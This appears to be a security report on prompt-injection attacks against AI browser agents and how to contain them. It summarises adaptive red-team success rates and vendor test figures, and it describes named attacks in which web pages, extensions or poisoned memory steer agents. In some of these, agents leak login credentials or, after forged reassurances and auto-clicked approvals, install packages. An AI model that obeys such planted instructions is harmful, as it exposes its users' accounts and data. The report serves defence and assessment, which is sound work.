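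They ran this attack against seven models. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. After revising them, the attacker succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95 per cent against Kimi K2, the least resistant. These rates are for models in a test environment, and finished browsers may add other protections.

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a description of each defence and up to ten rounds of practice on each page. The attacks then compromised a browser agent in 92 per cent of runs, averaged over 11 defences. This is weak evidence about the leading commercial products, because the agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that was compromised 89 per cent of the time with no defence.

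SnapGuard, a screenshot detector, held compromises to 16 per cent when the attacks were fixed, but the rate rose to 81 per cent when the attacker adapted. The earlier result was partly an accident, because plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots made most pages simple enough to trigger the detector's check on image complexity. Testing only fixed attacks would have overstated how much protection SnapGuard provided.

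Real attackers can get such detailed feedback by buying the same product and practising on their own copy, even if a stranger's browser wouldn't provide it. They may not even need the same model. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them unchanged on browser agents running two other models. The pages compromised those agents in 84 and 95 per cent of runs. In the BrowseSafe++ experiments, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, though there the attacker had worked on each model separately.

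Fixed collections of attacks are still useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability, but they need regular additions. Among the real injections, Chen and colleagues had seen 481 distinct combinations of attack type, position and goal by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026.

### What the vendors measure and publish

Unlike outside examiners, vendors can test before release and see inside the product. Google uses automated red-teaming, attacking Chrome's agent to find its weaknesses, and also invites outsiders to look for them. Parker says Chrome's reward programme will pay up to $20,000 to people who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries. He does not publish the attack success rate from Google's own tests.

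Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in each browser environment. The attacker's success rate was 8.0 per cent with the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the browser extension's old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with its improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8 per cent with the model alone to 1.9 per cent with the improved safeguards. Software around the model therefore provided most of the protection, so an examiner who tests a Claude model without that software will not measure how well the product resists attack.

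Later models resist such attacks better. Citing Anthropic's system card, the document released with a new model, The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than on any other area of agent safety.

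Those results are no longer the latest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card that followed in November. Anyone assessing the Claude extension should find out which model it runs, then check that model's system card for the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

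OpenAI has described its testing mostly without figures. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said it had extensively red-teamed its browser agent, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added overlapping safeguards. It still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI does not appear to have published an attack success rate for its browser products comparable to Anthropic's. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Perplexity's researchers.

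Perplexity's published rates are for the seven models in BrowseSafe++, not for Comet. The closest thing to a test of a safeguard is an experiment with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Within 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 94 per cent of tasks without Perplexity's detector and on 84 per cent when the detector screened each page. The detector helped more when the attacker had only eight attempts, reducing the success rate from 79 to 60 per cent.

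| Target | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | 100 per environment | Model only | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | 100 per environment | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in a sandbox | 64 per task | Model only | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in a sandbox | 64 per task | Model only | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a sandbox | 64 per task | Model only | 93.6% |
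| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a sandbox | 64 per task | Perplexity's detector | 84.2% |

The percentages in the table count different things, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 is safer than Sonnet 5. Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number the model encountered. Chen and colleagues count a task as lost if any of the 64 attempts succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten environments and succeeds 14 times in total. Anthropic's method gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues' method gives 100 per cent if every environment had at least one success, and 10 per cent if all 14 successes were in one environment.

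Vendors' tests also differ in their attackers, goals and surroundings. VentureBeat compared results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment and on a graphical interface, which the model operates by looking at a screen. In the coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. On the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If one model's results vary this much, comparing vendors requires a shared set of tasks and attackers, which they have not agreed on.

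Anthropic's published evaluations include external red-teaming and a live bug bounty (which pays outsiders for the flaws they find), as well as a separate browser test, but the company still chooses what to release.

### BioShocking

In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six products it tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. LayerX called the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is tricked into believing in a false reality.

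LayerX's researchers built a web page containing a puzzle and asked six agents to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers to simple sums, which led the agents to act as if the usual rules did not apply. The last stage told them to open another address and copy the text there. That address led to the user's work repository on GitHub, and the text was a set of login credentials. All six agents copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker as part of the game. LayerX had prepared a harmless file for the test.

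LayerX had reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to its table of responses, only OpenAI fixed it. Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic tried to patch the problem but failed, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats LayerX's account and says that *Infosecurity Magazine* had contacted the vendors. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, the browser in which it fixed the problem.

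LayerX sells browser security, including for Comet, one of the products it attacked. TechIntelPro's *LayerX Pioneers Enterprise Security for Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser* (2025) carries the company's announcement that it was the first enterprise browser security vendor to support Comet. A buyer should therefore be careful with LayerX's claim that an attacker can make an AI browser carry out any instruction, since the demonstration involved copying one file. LayerX also doesn't say how many attempts it made, so its result is not an attack success rate. The user also had to ask the agent to play a stranger's game, which is a less common request than asking for a summary.

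The demonstration is still good evidence that these six products could leak credentials from a logged-in account. LayerX's game worked on both Comet and the Claude extension, which had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's plain injections. An examiner who tries only direct commands will miss attacks that first change how the agent interprets its task.

### What a low rate means over many pages

Even a 1 per cent success rate matters, because an agent may read many pages. Suppose each hostile page independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that the agent resists all of 100 such pages is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63 per cent.

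The same arithmetic limits what an examiner can conclude when every attack fails. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 300 failed attacks, an examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but cannot say that it is zero. The 95 per cent upper limit after *n* trials without a success is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such trials. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, the limit is about 2.3 per cent, if the scenarios are independent and typical of the attacks that matter.

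Those conditions are hard to meet even with fixed attacks. Repeating ten injections 30 times each gives 300 runs but tests only ten different attacks. If the agent recognises an injection in one run, it will probably recognise it in most of the other 29.

The first calculation is unreliable against adaptive attackers because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. The original injections succeeded against Kimi K2 on 0.59 per cent of tasks. If every attempt had kept that chance, 64 attempts would have succeeded on about 31 per cent of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 95 per cent. The calculation can also overestimate the attacker's success. For Claude Sonnet 5 it predicts 73 per cent, but the attacker reached only 31 per cent, which suggests that on many tasks, none of its approaches worked.

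An attacker can test in private and publish only the version that works, so users would not necessarily see the failed attempts. The first hostile page a user meets may be the attacker's 64th draft. If the attacker then posts that version on 100 pages, the results are no longer independent, and an agent steered by one of those pages will probably be steered by most of the others.

The limit of 3/*n* also does not hold against an adaptive attacker, because it applies only to attacks like those in the test. At GPT-5.5's original rate of 0.49 per cent, an examiner who ran 300 of the unrevised injections would have a 23 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. The examiner could then correctly report a rate below 1 per cent for those injections, although the attacker that could revise them succeeded on 65 per cent of tasks. Running more of the same injections would lower the reported limit but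 not the adaptive attacker's success rate.

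## Choosing where the agent runs and what it can touch

No test can show that an agent will never follow a hostile instruction, so it makes sense to assume that it will someday when choosing where it runs. That choice determines which accounts, files and devices the agent can reach when that happens.

This precaution is still worth taking, even though defences have improved. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, reports new tests with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. With the extension's full safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The same month, the security firm Zenity Labs showed that it could hijack five products, including Claude in Chrome, through ordinary content. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, an email,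 a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough. The demonstrations don't measure how often such attacks succeed, but they are reason enough to plan for one that does.

### Five places to run an agent

A browser profile holds one user's cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. Most consumer agents run in the user's everyday profile because the logins are already there. Anthropic promotes its extension partly as a way to reach internal dashboards, old systems and vendor portals that Claude can't otherwise connect to. A hijacked agent in this profile can act in every account where the user is logged in, though it may not be able to read the saved passwords. In the personal post *When your user is an AI agent*, natorion, a developer who works on Chrome's tools for agents, writes that the model in Chrome's own agent has no direct access to saved passwords and that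 the user confirms each sign-in.

All the tabs in a profile share the same cookies, so giving the agent its own tab or window is not enough to isolate it. Chrome's separation of sites into different processes doesn't help much either, because agents often have to work across that barrier to complete their tasks, as Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead*.

A separate browser profile has its own extensions and starts with no logins, so the user can sign in only to the sites the agent needs. The browser still runs on the same computer and network, so the agent may be able to open the settings page of a router or printer.

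In a logged-out mode, the agent sees what websites show to visitors who haven't signed in. ChatGPT Atlas had such a mode, and a temporary profile does much the same if nobody signs in. A hijacked agent could still post the user's request, including any private details in it, on a public page. It could also read company pages that are open to anyone on the office network.

A virtual machine keeps the agent away from the user's files. A container is lighter, but it shares the core of the computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let the agent escape. The program that controls the browser also has to run inside the virtual machine or container, because a coding agent that runs on the laptop can still open the laptop's files even if its browser is in a virtual machine. Virtual machines also commonly share the laptop's network connection, so someone has to block local addresses separately.

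Running the browser on the vendor's servers keeps it away from the user's files and network. But the user has to log in to websites there, so the vendor holds the live sessions. The vendor also decides when to update the browser and can fall far behind, as Browserbase once did with Director.

The table covers the case where an attacker fully controls the agent. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows, is a general-purpose tool and not an agent product.

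| Place and example | Logged-in accounts | Saved passwords | Files on the computer | Local network | Other tabs | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile (Claude in Chrome) | All of them | Those filled into a page, in some products | Depends on the product | Yes | Yes, in many products | Nothing |
| Separate profile (Chrome DevTools MCP by default) | Those the user logs in to there | Those saved there | Whatever the driving program can open | Yes | Only in that profile | Has to log in again |
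| Logged out (Chrome DevTools MCP with a temporary profile) | None | None | Whatever the driving program can open | Yes | Only in that profile | Tasks that need an account |
| Virtual machine or container (Windows Sandbox) | Those the user logs in to inside it | Those saved inside it | Shared folders | Yes, unless blocked | Only inside it | Time on setup and moving files |
| Vendor's servers (Browserbase's Director) | Those the user logs in to there | Those given to the vendor | Uploaded files | No | Only in the remote browser | Control of the sessions |

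### A perfect virtual machine and a deleted mailbox

Suppose a user has a virtual machine from which no program can reach the laptop. The user logs in to webmail inside it and asks the agent to clear out old newsletters. A hostile message causes the agent to delete a year of correspondence and empty the bin. The mail provider's server carries out the deletions as it would for the user.

The user notices, shuts down the virtual machine and restores yesterday's copy. This restores the machine's disk but not the mail, which is also gone from the user's phone because the phone displays the same mailbox. The virtual machine worked as intended and protected the laptop, but the attacker didn't need access to the laptop.

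Patching the browser would not have helped either. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes product flaws, which the vendor can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which remains after every patch. Borah argues that companies treated the two as one problem in 2026 and got "two clean patch cycles" without reducing their exposure.

The user can reduce that authority by choosing which accounts to log in to. An agent that sorts newsletters could have its own mailbox, to which the user forwards only newsletters. A shopping agent could use an account with no stored card, and an agent that prepares reports could have a read-only account on the company's system. Separate accounts take some effort to maintain, and not every service offers restricted ones, but they limit the damage, because a hijacked agent in the newsletter mailbox can delete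 only newsletters.

A virtual machine is worth setting up when the agent will download files, run code or install software. If the agent will only use websites, a separate browser profile logged in to two accounts is safer than a virtual machine logged in to twenty.

### What remote debugging exposes

Programs outside the browser usually control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which Playwright and Chrome DevTools MCP use. Extensions with the "debugger" permission, such as Claude in Chrome, get a restricted version. Google designed CDP for developers' own tools and assumed that whatever connected to it was trustworthy, so connecting requires no password or key. When someone starts Chrome with a debugging port open, any program on the computer can find the port and connect.

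natorion lists what a connected program can do. It can read every cookie, including those that the browser hides from scripts in web pages. It can attach to any open tab, read the full page and the data that sites store in the browser, run JavaScript there, and intercept network traffic. Access to the cookies themselves is especially serious. An agent that only clicks can use a login while it is running, but someone who copies the cookie can often use the login from another computer after the agent has stopped.

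Since Chrome 136, the debugging port no longer works with Chrome's default profile, so a developer has to specify a separate data directory, which has its own cookies, history and encryption key. Chrome's tools can also create incognito-style contexts with separate cookies inside one browser. These are useful for testing a chat application with two users, but they are not a security boundary, because a program connected to the browser can attach to pages in all of them.

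In December 2025 Google added an approved way for coding agents to use the everyday profile, by attaching to a browser that is already running, with its logins (*Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*, 2025). Google gives the example of an agent investigating a fault on a page behind a sign-in without signing in again. A separate profile remained the default for Chrome DevTools MCP.

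Attaching to a live session has several safeguards:

- The user has to turn on remote debugging on a settings page meant for developers.
- Chrome asks for permission each time a program requests a connection.
- The permission ends when the program disconnects or the browser restarts.
- A banner says that automated test software is controlling Chrome for as long as the connection lasts.

The user approves the connection but not each action that follows, so one click on "Allow" lets the agent read every tab in the profile. A program can also avoid further prompts by staying connected. In *Google Chrome with direct AI Agents interface*, ndurner describes having OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, run a background helper that holds the connection open. ndurner warns that the helper may have no access controls, so other programs on the computer might be able to use it to reach the browser without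 another prompt from Chrome.

Developers have asked Google to keep approvals in effect after a restart. The Chrome team replied that it knew of no simple way to do this without making the user's data easily available to any program on the machine. When natorion wrote, the team was discussing three designs and had released none.

natorion argues that connecting a coding agent to a local browser is about as risky as giving it a terminal, which many developers already do. This is fair as far as the computer is concerned, since a program with a terminal can already read much of what is on the disk. But the browser adds live sessions on other companies' servers, as well as a supply of text from strangers. natorion also compares the arrangement to sharing a screen with a colleague, and accepts that the comparison fails when hundreds of sessions run overnight with nobody watching. A developer who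 can reproduce a fault in a separate profile has no need to attach the agent to the everyday one.

### Extensions that give the agent orders

Hostile instructions can also come from another extension in the same browser. In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which one ordinary-looking extension took over AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

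The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains the design that all five share. The part of the assistant in the browser can see pages and take actions, while software on the vendor's servers decides what to do. The browser part accepts commands from a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. Many extensions have permission to change web pages, which ad blockers need to work. Forever Security's extension used that permission and another common one to put its own code into the trusted page, then sent commands as if it were the vendor.

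The consequences depended on how much power each vendor had given its assistant. On Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could control the agent but could not read local files. On Chrome, it could read files, take screenshots, and switch on the camera and microphone, but could not control the agent. The consequences were worst on Comet, where the extension could control the agent, read files, take screenshots and obtain the browsing history. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has warned more generally that a highly privileged assistant may let attackers issue commands to the core of the browser.

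Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, before the researchers described it publicly, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. Both are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where the Chrome flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw 4.2. The other three findings are not listed, and Forever Security is the only source for them, so a company that relies on the catalogue would not have learned of them. Forever Security reports payments of $600 to $7,000 from each of the five vendors, which suggests they took the reports seriously.

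These were demonstrations, and the user had to have installed the attacker's extension. A hostile extension that can change web pages can already do serious harm, but browsers are supposed to confine that harm to web pages. An extension with these permissions should not be able to open a file on the disk or turn on a camera, and the AI features let it do both.

In late April 2026, LayerX reported a related flaw in Claude in Chrome, called ClaudeBleed. Anthropic's extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts that other extensions had put there. LayerX used an extension with no permissions to make Claude act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. In May, Anthropic stopped outside scripts from sending Claude free text and limited them to nine fixed tasks.

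Another company, Manifold Security, found that this was not enough. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks, because Anthropic's code did not check whether a click came from a person or a script. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' criticism that the May fix changed which requests outsiders could make without changing who could make them.

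Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 when Claude was set to ask before acting, which meant the user still had to approve the forged task. The rating rose to 9.6 when the user had chosen "Act without asking", which let the task run silently. The attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable alike, so a low success rate for attacks through web pages doesn't show that this route is safe.

Manifold also found that the extension could start in a mode that skips permission checks if its internal address included a certain setting. Anthropic replied that only the extension adds this setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News agrees that an outsider could not reach the setting directly, but notes that a future bug might expose it.

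Anthropic closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It later marked that internal report as resolved. The Hacker News then unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both weaknesses still there. The publication knew of no patch as of 14 July.

Anthropic's August announcement does not mention the problem, but it introduces a new default that lets Claude approve actions by itself when a classifier rates them as safe and consistent with the user's request. The classifier may be less useful against this kind of attack, because a forged task looks like a request from the user. Anyone who depends on the extension should ask Anthropic whether the current version rejects forged clicks, or unpack it and check.

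Running the agent in a profile with no other extensions blocks both BragJack and the forged click, because an extension in one profile cannot change pages in another. This is a strong reason to use a separate profile, and the only drawback is having to log in again.

It does not block an attack that travels through the user's AI account. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, a report published by Forever Security on 4 November 2026, describes such an attack on Claude Dispatch, which lets users send work from a phone or browser to Anthropic's desktop application. An extension that could control claude.ai could also give orders to the desktop agent, even on another computer. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but the extension sent reassuring messages in the user's name and clicked the approval buttons itself. The package then opened the calculator, a harmless way to prove that the attacker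 could run programs.

Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack. A company could put the desktop agent in a carefully built virtual machine and still be exposed through an employee's home browser, if both are signed in to the same Claude account.

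### Hostile instructions in the agent's memory

Many assistants keep notes about the user or summaries of past chats and add them to the model's input in later tasks. An attacker who gets a false fact or an instruction into those notes no longer needs the user to visit the hostile page. The fake bank phone number that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe works this way, and nothing on the screen shows which page the number came from.

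Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July. Poisoned memory is a particular problem for anyone who relies on disposable browsers. If the vendor stores the memory with the user's account, deleting the profile or virtual machine does not remove the planted instruction, which returns as soon as the user signs in from a clean one.

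The safest arrangement is to turn off the agent's memory, or to give the agent its own AI account so that nothing it learns reaches the user's other chats. To check whether this works, an examiner can put a harmless, distinctive fact on a test page, have the agent read it, then close the browser and delete the profile. The examiner then signs in from a new profile and asks a question that the fact would answer. If the answer includes the fact, the product stored it outside the browser. The examiner should then clear the memory in the product's settings and ask again, because the delete button may remove the visible note but leave the old chat, from which the assistant can recover the fact.

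### Withdrawing access

Closing the agent's window leaves most of its access in place. Someone who suspects a hijacking, or has just finished with an agent, should work in this order:

1. Disconnect the agent. Turn off remote debugging, stop any helper program that holds a connection open, and remove extensions that nobody recognises. An extension that is still running could capture the new logins and passwords.
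2. From a clean browser, use each website's option to sign out of all devices. Deleting cookies from the computer removes only the local copies, and a stolen copy keeps working until the website ends the session. Change any password that the agent could have seen.
3. Look for access that the agent created. This includes access tokens, connected applications, mail-forwarding rules and new collaborators on shared projects. Changing the password does not necessarily cancel any of these.
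4. Open the AI account, disconnect it from services such as mail and calendars, and clear its memory and past chats.
5. Delete the profile, virtual machine or remote browser.

The user carries out the steps for logins and tokens on each website, so the work grows with the number of accounts the agent could use. Cleaning up after an agent with two logins takes a few minutes. If the agent ran in an everyday profile, the user may not remember all the accounts it could use.

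Ideally, an agent's access to a resource would end automatically when the agent no longer needed it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Lingering Authority*. The system, PORTICO, gives the agent permission to use a resource for one part of a task and cancels it when that part is finished. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In the tests of cancellation, both versions completed the same tasks. When the agent then tried to reuse a permission it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed all ten.

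The test was small, and PORTICO needs someone to specify in advance which resources a task may require and when each permission should end. This is easier for a set of code files than for the open web. Chrome's remote debugging has a simpler form of expiring permission. Its approval ends with the connection, but the website logins the agent used remain valid.

Cancelling a permission also doesn't remove earlier context from the conversation, as Santos-Grueiro notes, so an agent that has lost access to a mailbox may still have last week's messages in its history. If it can still write to another site, it can reveal them there. The user should therefore start a new chat with memory off after withdrawing access.

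Some harm is permanent. A user can sometimes recover deleted mail from the provider or dispute a payment with the bank, but can't recall an email that someone has read or retrieve data that an attacker has copied. Changing a stolen password makes the stolen copy useless, but the user has no similar remedy for a stolen medical record or private message.

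## Limiting which websites the agent may use

An agent in a logged-in profile can open every account its user can, but most tasks need only two or three websites. Restricting the agent to those sites removes most of this inherited access. The user can set the limit by approving sites, the browser can infer it from the task, or an administrator can set it for a whole company.

Website owners may also want to limit what agents do on their sites. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file, agent-permissions.json, where a site would list the automated interactions it accepts. A travel site could let agents check seats but require a person's approval for bookings. A hijacked agent might ignore the file, so the browser or the software around the model has to enforce the limits that protect the user.

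### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's system for Chrome, Agent Origin Sets, chooses the sites separately for each session. Parker describes the full design, which works like this:

1. The planning model, which reads pages and chooses the agent's next action, proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the user's task. It doesn't see the content of web pages, so a page cannot give it instructions.
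3. Each approved origin goes into one of two sets. The agent may only read from a read-only origin. On a read-writable origin it may also click and type.
4. The browser withholds from the model any frame whose origin is not on the list. The user sees a banner advertisement, but the model does not.
5. If the planning model wants to open a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vets the agent's actions, first checks whether the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself.
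6. Ordinary code restricts the addresses that the model writes to known, public ones.

The last rule guards against addresses that carry private data to an attacker's server, such as attacker.example/?code=481516. An address made up for this purpose is unlikely to be known and public, so Chrome should refuse it. Parker does not explain how Chrome decides which addresses are known.

The design also covers tools the agent can call outside web pages. Chrome separates calls that read data from calls that write it, and checks that each call is appropriate for the task.

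Enforcement of the origin sets is reliable, because a frame the model never receives cannot influence it. Choosing new origins is less reliable, because it depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Although an attacker can't show the critic a persuasive page, they can register a domain name that might look relevant, such as one containing "grocery-checkout" for a shopping task.

Agent Origin Sets would probably have stopped the attack on OpenAI's Operator in which a GitHub issue sent the agent to fetch an email address from Hacker News. The user had asked only about the GitHub issue, so the critic would have had no reason to approve Hacker News or the attacker's domain.

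### The simpler version that Google released first

Google first released only part of the design. In December 2025 Parker wrote that the first version "just tracks the read-writeable set". He did not say what this meant for reading. Either the agent could type on every site it was allowed to read, or Chrome did not limit reading by origin.

Tests from early 2026 fit the second possibility better. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini read embedded frames from any site, which the full design is supposed to prevent. This evidence is not conclusive, because the gating function might have classified their test frames as relevant.

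A separate read-only set reduces the number of ways data can move between sites. Suppose an agent may use *n* origins and can type on *w* of them. Each writable origin can receive data from any of the other *n* − 1, so there are *w*(*n* − 1) possible routes. With ten origins, there are 90 routes if all are writable and nine if only one is.

Google's more recent descriptions don't make clear whether Chrome now has both sets. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, says that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and stops a compromised agent from acting on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. It mentions neither a read-only set nor withheld frames.

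To test for withheld frames, an examiner can put a distinctive fact in a frame unrelated to the task and see whether the fact reaches auto browse. To test for a read-only set, the examiner can use a task that requires the agent only to read one site but to type on another. The examiner puts a text box on the first site with a request to fill it in. If the agent types there, Chrome has not made that site read-only.

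### One shopping task

Suppose a user asks the agent to read a recipe and put the ingredients in a basket at an online supermarket. The user is logged in to the supermarket, a webmail account and a bank. Under the full design, the recipe site should be in the read-only set, the supermarket in the read-writable set, and the webmail and bank sites in neither.

The recipe page has a hostile advertisement in a frame from an advertising company's domain. Chrome withholds the frame, so the model never reads the advertisement. But if the supermarket serves a sponsored listing from its own origin, the listing is part of a permitted page, so the model reads it.

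The model also reads a hostile review on the supermarket's site. If the agent follows the review, the result depends on what the review tells it to do:

| Instruction in the review | Result under the full design |
|---|---|
| Open the webmail and read the latest message | Blocked, if the critic sees that webmail has nothing to do with groceries |
| Put the user's home address into a web address on the attacker's server | Blocked, because the address is not a known, public one |
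| Post the home address as a comment on the recipe site | Blocked, because the recipe site is read-only |
| Post the home address as a public question about a product | Allowed |
| Change the delivery address | Allowed |
| Add an expensive bottle of oil to the basket | Allowed |

The allowed actions all take place on a site where the agent has to click and type to do its job. Chrome's other checks, such as pausing before a purchase, may catch some of them, but the origin sets do not distinguish between buying the ordinary olive oil and buying the expensive one.

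Whether the block on webmail protects the user's messages also depends on which pages the user has already shared. Parker says the planning model can use pages that the user has explicitly shared in the session. If the user had shared the mail tab to find a shopping list, the model would already have access to the messages, and the agent could post one as a product question without opening the webmail.

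An attacker might even get data out without having the agent type anything. Suppose the supermarket lets outside sellers list products, and the attacker has 1,000 listings and can see which ones get visits. The attacker could use a review to tell the agent to open the listing whose number matches the last three digits of the customer's phone number. Each such visit would reveal three digits without the agent leaving the supermarket's site. *AgentTell* measured a similar leak, in which an agent's choice on one site revealed what it had learned on another.

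Origin limits protect least on large services that host both private and public material. On GitHub, an issue written by a stranger and the user's private code have the same origin. An agent allowed to use GitHub to answer the issue can also open the private code if the user's login gives access to it.

### Asking the user about each site

Extensions more often leave the choice of sites to the user. When Claude in Chrome is set to "Manually approve", it writes a plan listing the websites it intends to use. The user approves or changes the plan, and Claude has to ask again before it uses a site that isn't listed. This gives good protection if Claude writes the plan before it reads anything hostile. But in the side panel Claude can already see the current page, so text on that page could influence the list it asks the user to approve.

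Anthropic also lets the user approve a single action or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Even on a site with standing approval, Claude asks before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters sensitive information. On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action. The user can view the approved sites and revoke their approval in the extension's settings.

Users who keep the default mode, "Automatically approve", may not be shown a plan to approve. Anthropic's guide for administrators says Claude asks before acting on a new site, but not whether it does so in every mode. An examiner can check the default mode by giving Claude a task that involves two sites it has never used.

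Anthropic's documentation also contradicts itself about the least restrictive mode, "Skip all approvals". The permissions guide says that Claude does not pause to ask in this mode, but later says that Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information "regardless of your permission mode". A test page with a made-up identity number would show which statement is true.

The ChatGPT extension gained control of tabs in October 2026. In *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, Rijo (2026) reports that its Chat mode only reads open tabs, while its Work mode can act in them. Separating the modes helps limit the agent's actions, but Chat can still read a private page.

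According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Chrome extension*, the company's coding agent, Codex, asks the user before it interacts with each new website in Chrome. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Another setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", turns off these prompts for all websites. Users can't permanently approve access to their browsing history, so Codex must ask each time. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that after the October update, users could allow a site once, allow it permanently, or allow all sites.

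These approvals are broader than they may seem. OpenAI bases them on the host, such as example.com, which is only one part of an origin. One approval could therefore cover two company applications on different ports of the same server, even though their origins differ. Approving a page may also let an agent read content embedded from other sites, since the Claude extension and others read embedded frames.

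Permanent approvals also outlast the task. If a user chooses to always allow a webmail site in March, an agent that is hijacked while shopping in December can still use that site. Approving sites for one chat at a time avoids this but requires more prompts.

The extensions enforce these per-site approvals, not Chrome. When a user installs OpenAI's extension, Chrome may ask for permission to "read and change all your data on all websites", and OpenAI's software then decides which sites Codex may use. Anthropic's extension also has broad permissions and applies its own site rules. A flaw in either extension can therefore bypass the approvals, but a restriction that Chrome places on the extension would still hold.

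Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Edge are complete browsers, so they could enforce limits more firmly than an extension can. But neither kept its assistant to a single site in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

### Rules that an administrator sets

A company can't rely on every employee to choose sites well, and it may have systems that no agent should open. Administrators can turn off AI browser features or limit which sites the features work on.

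Chrome has separate controls for the assistant and the agent. An administrator can block the assistant, Gemini in Chrome, with either the Gemini app setting or a browser policy called GeminiSettings. Another policy, GeminiActOnWebSettings, controls the agent, auto browse, and two more list the addresses where it may and may not act. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a guide for administrators, changes usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours. A 24-hour delay may be too long for a company responding to an attack.

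Chrome allows the Gemini integrations by default if an administrator has set no policy for its generative AI features. Google's documents conflict on whether this default affects auto browse in companies. The guide says auto browse is not available to managed users, meaning people whose browser or account a company controls. But in April 2026 Google announced it for eligible US users of Workspace, its office suite for organisations, and Berschadski's August post describes employees using it. The guide is probably out of date, so an administrator who wants auto browse off is safer setting the policy than relying on the guide.

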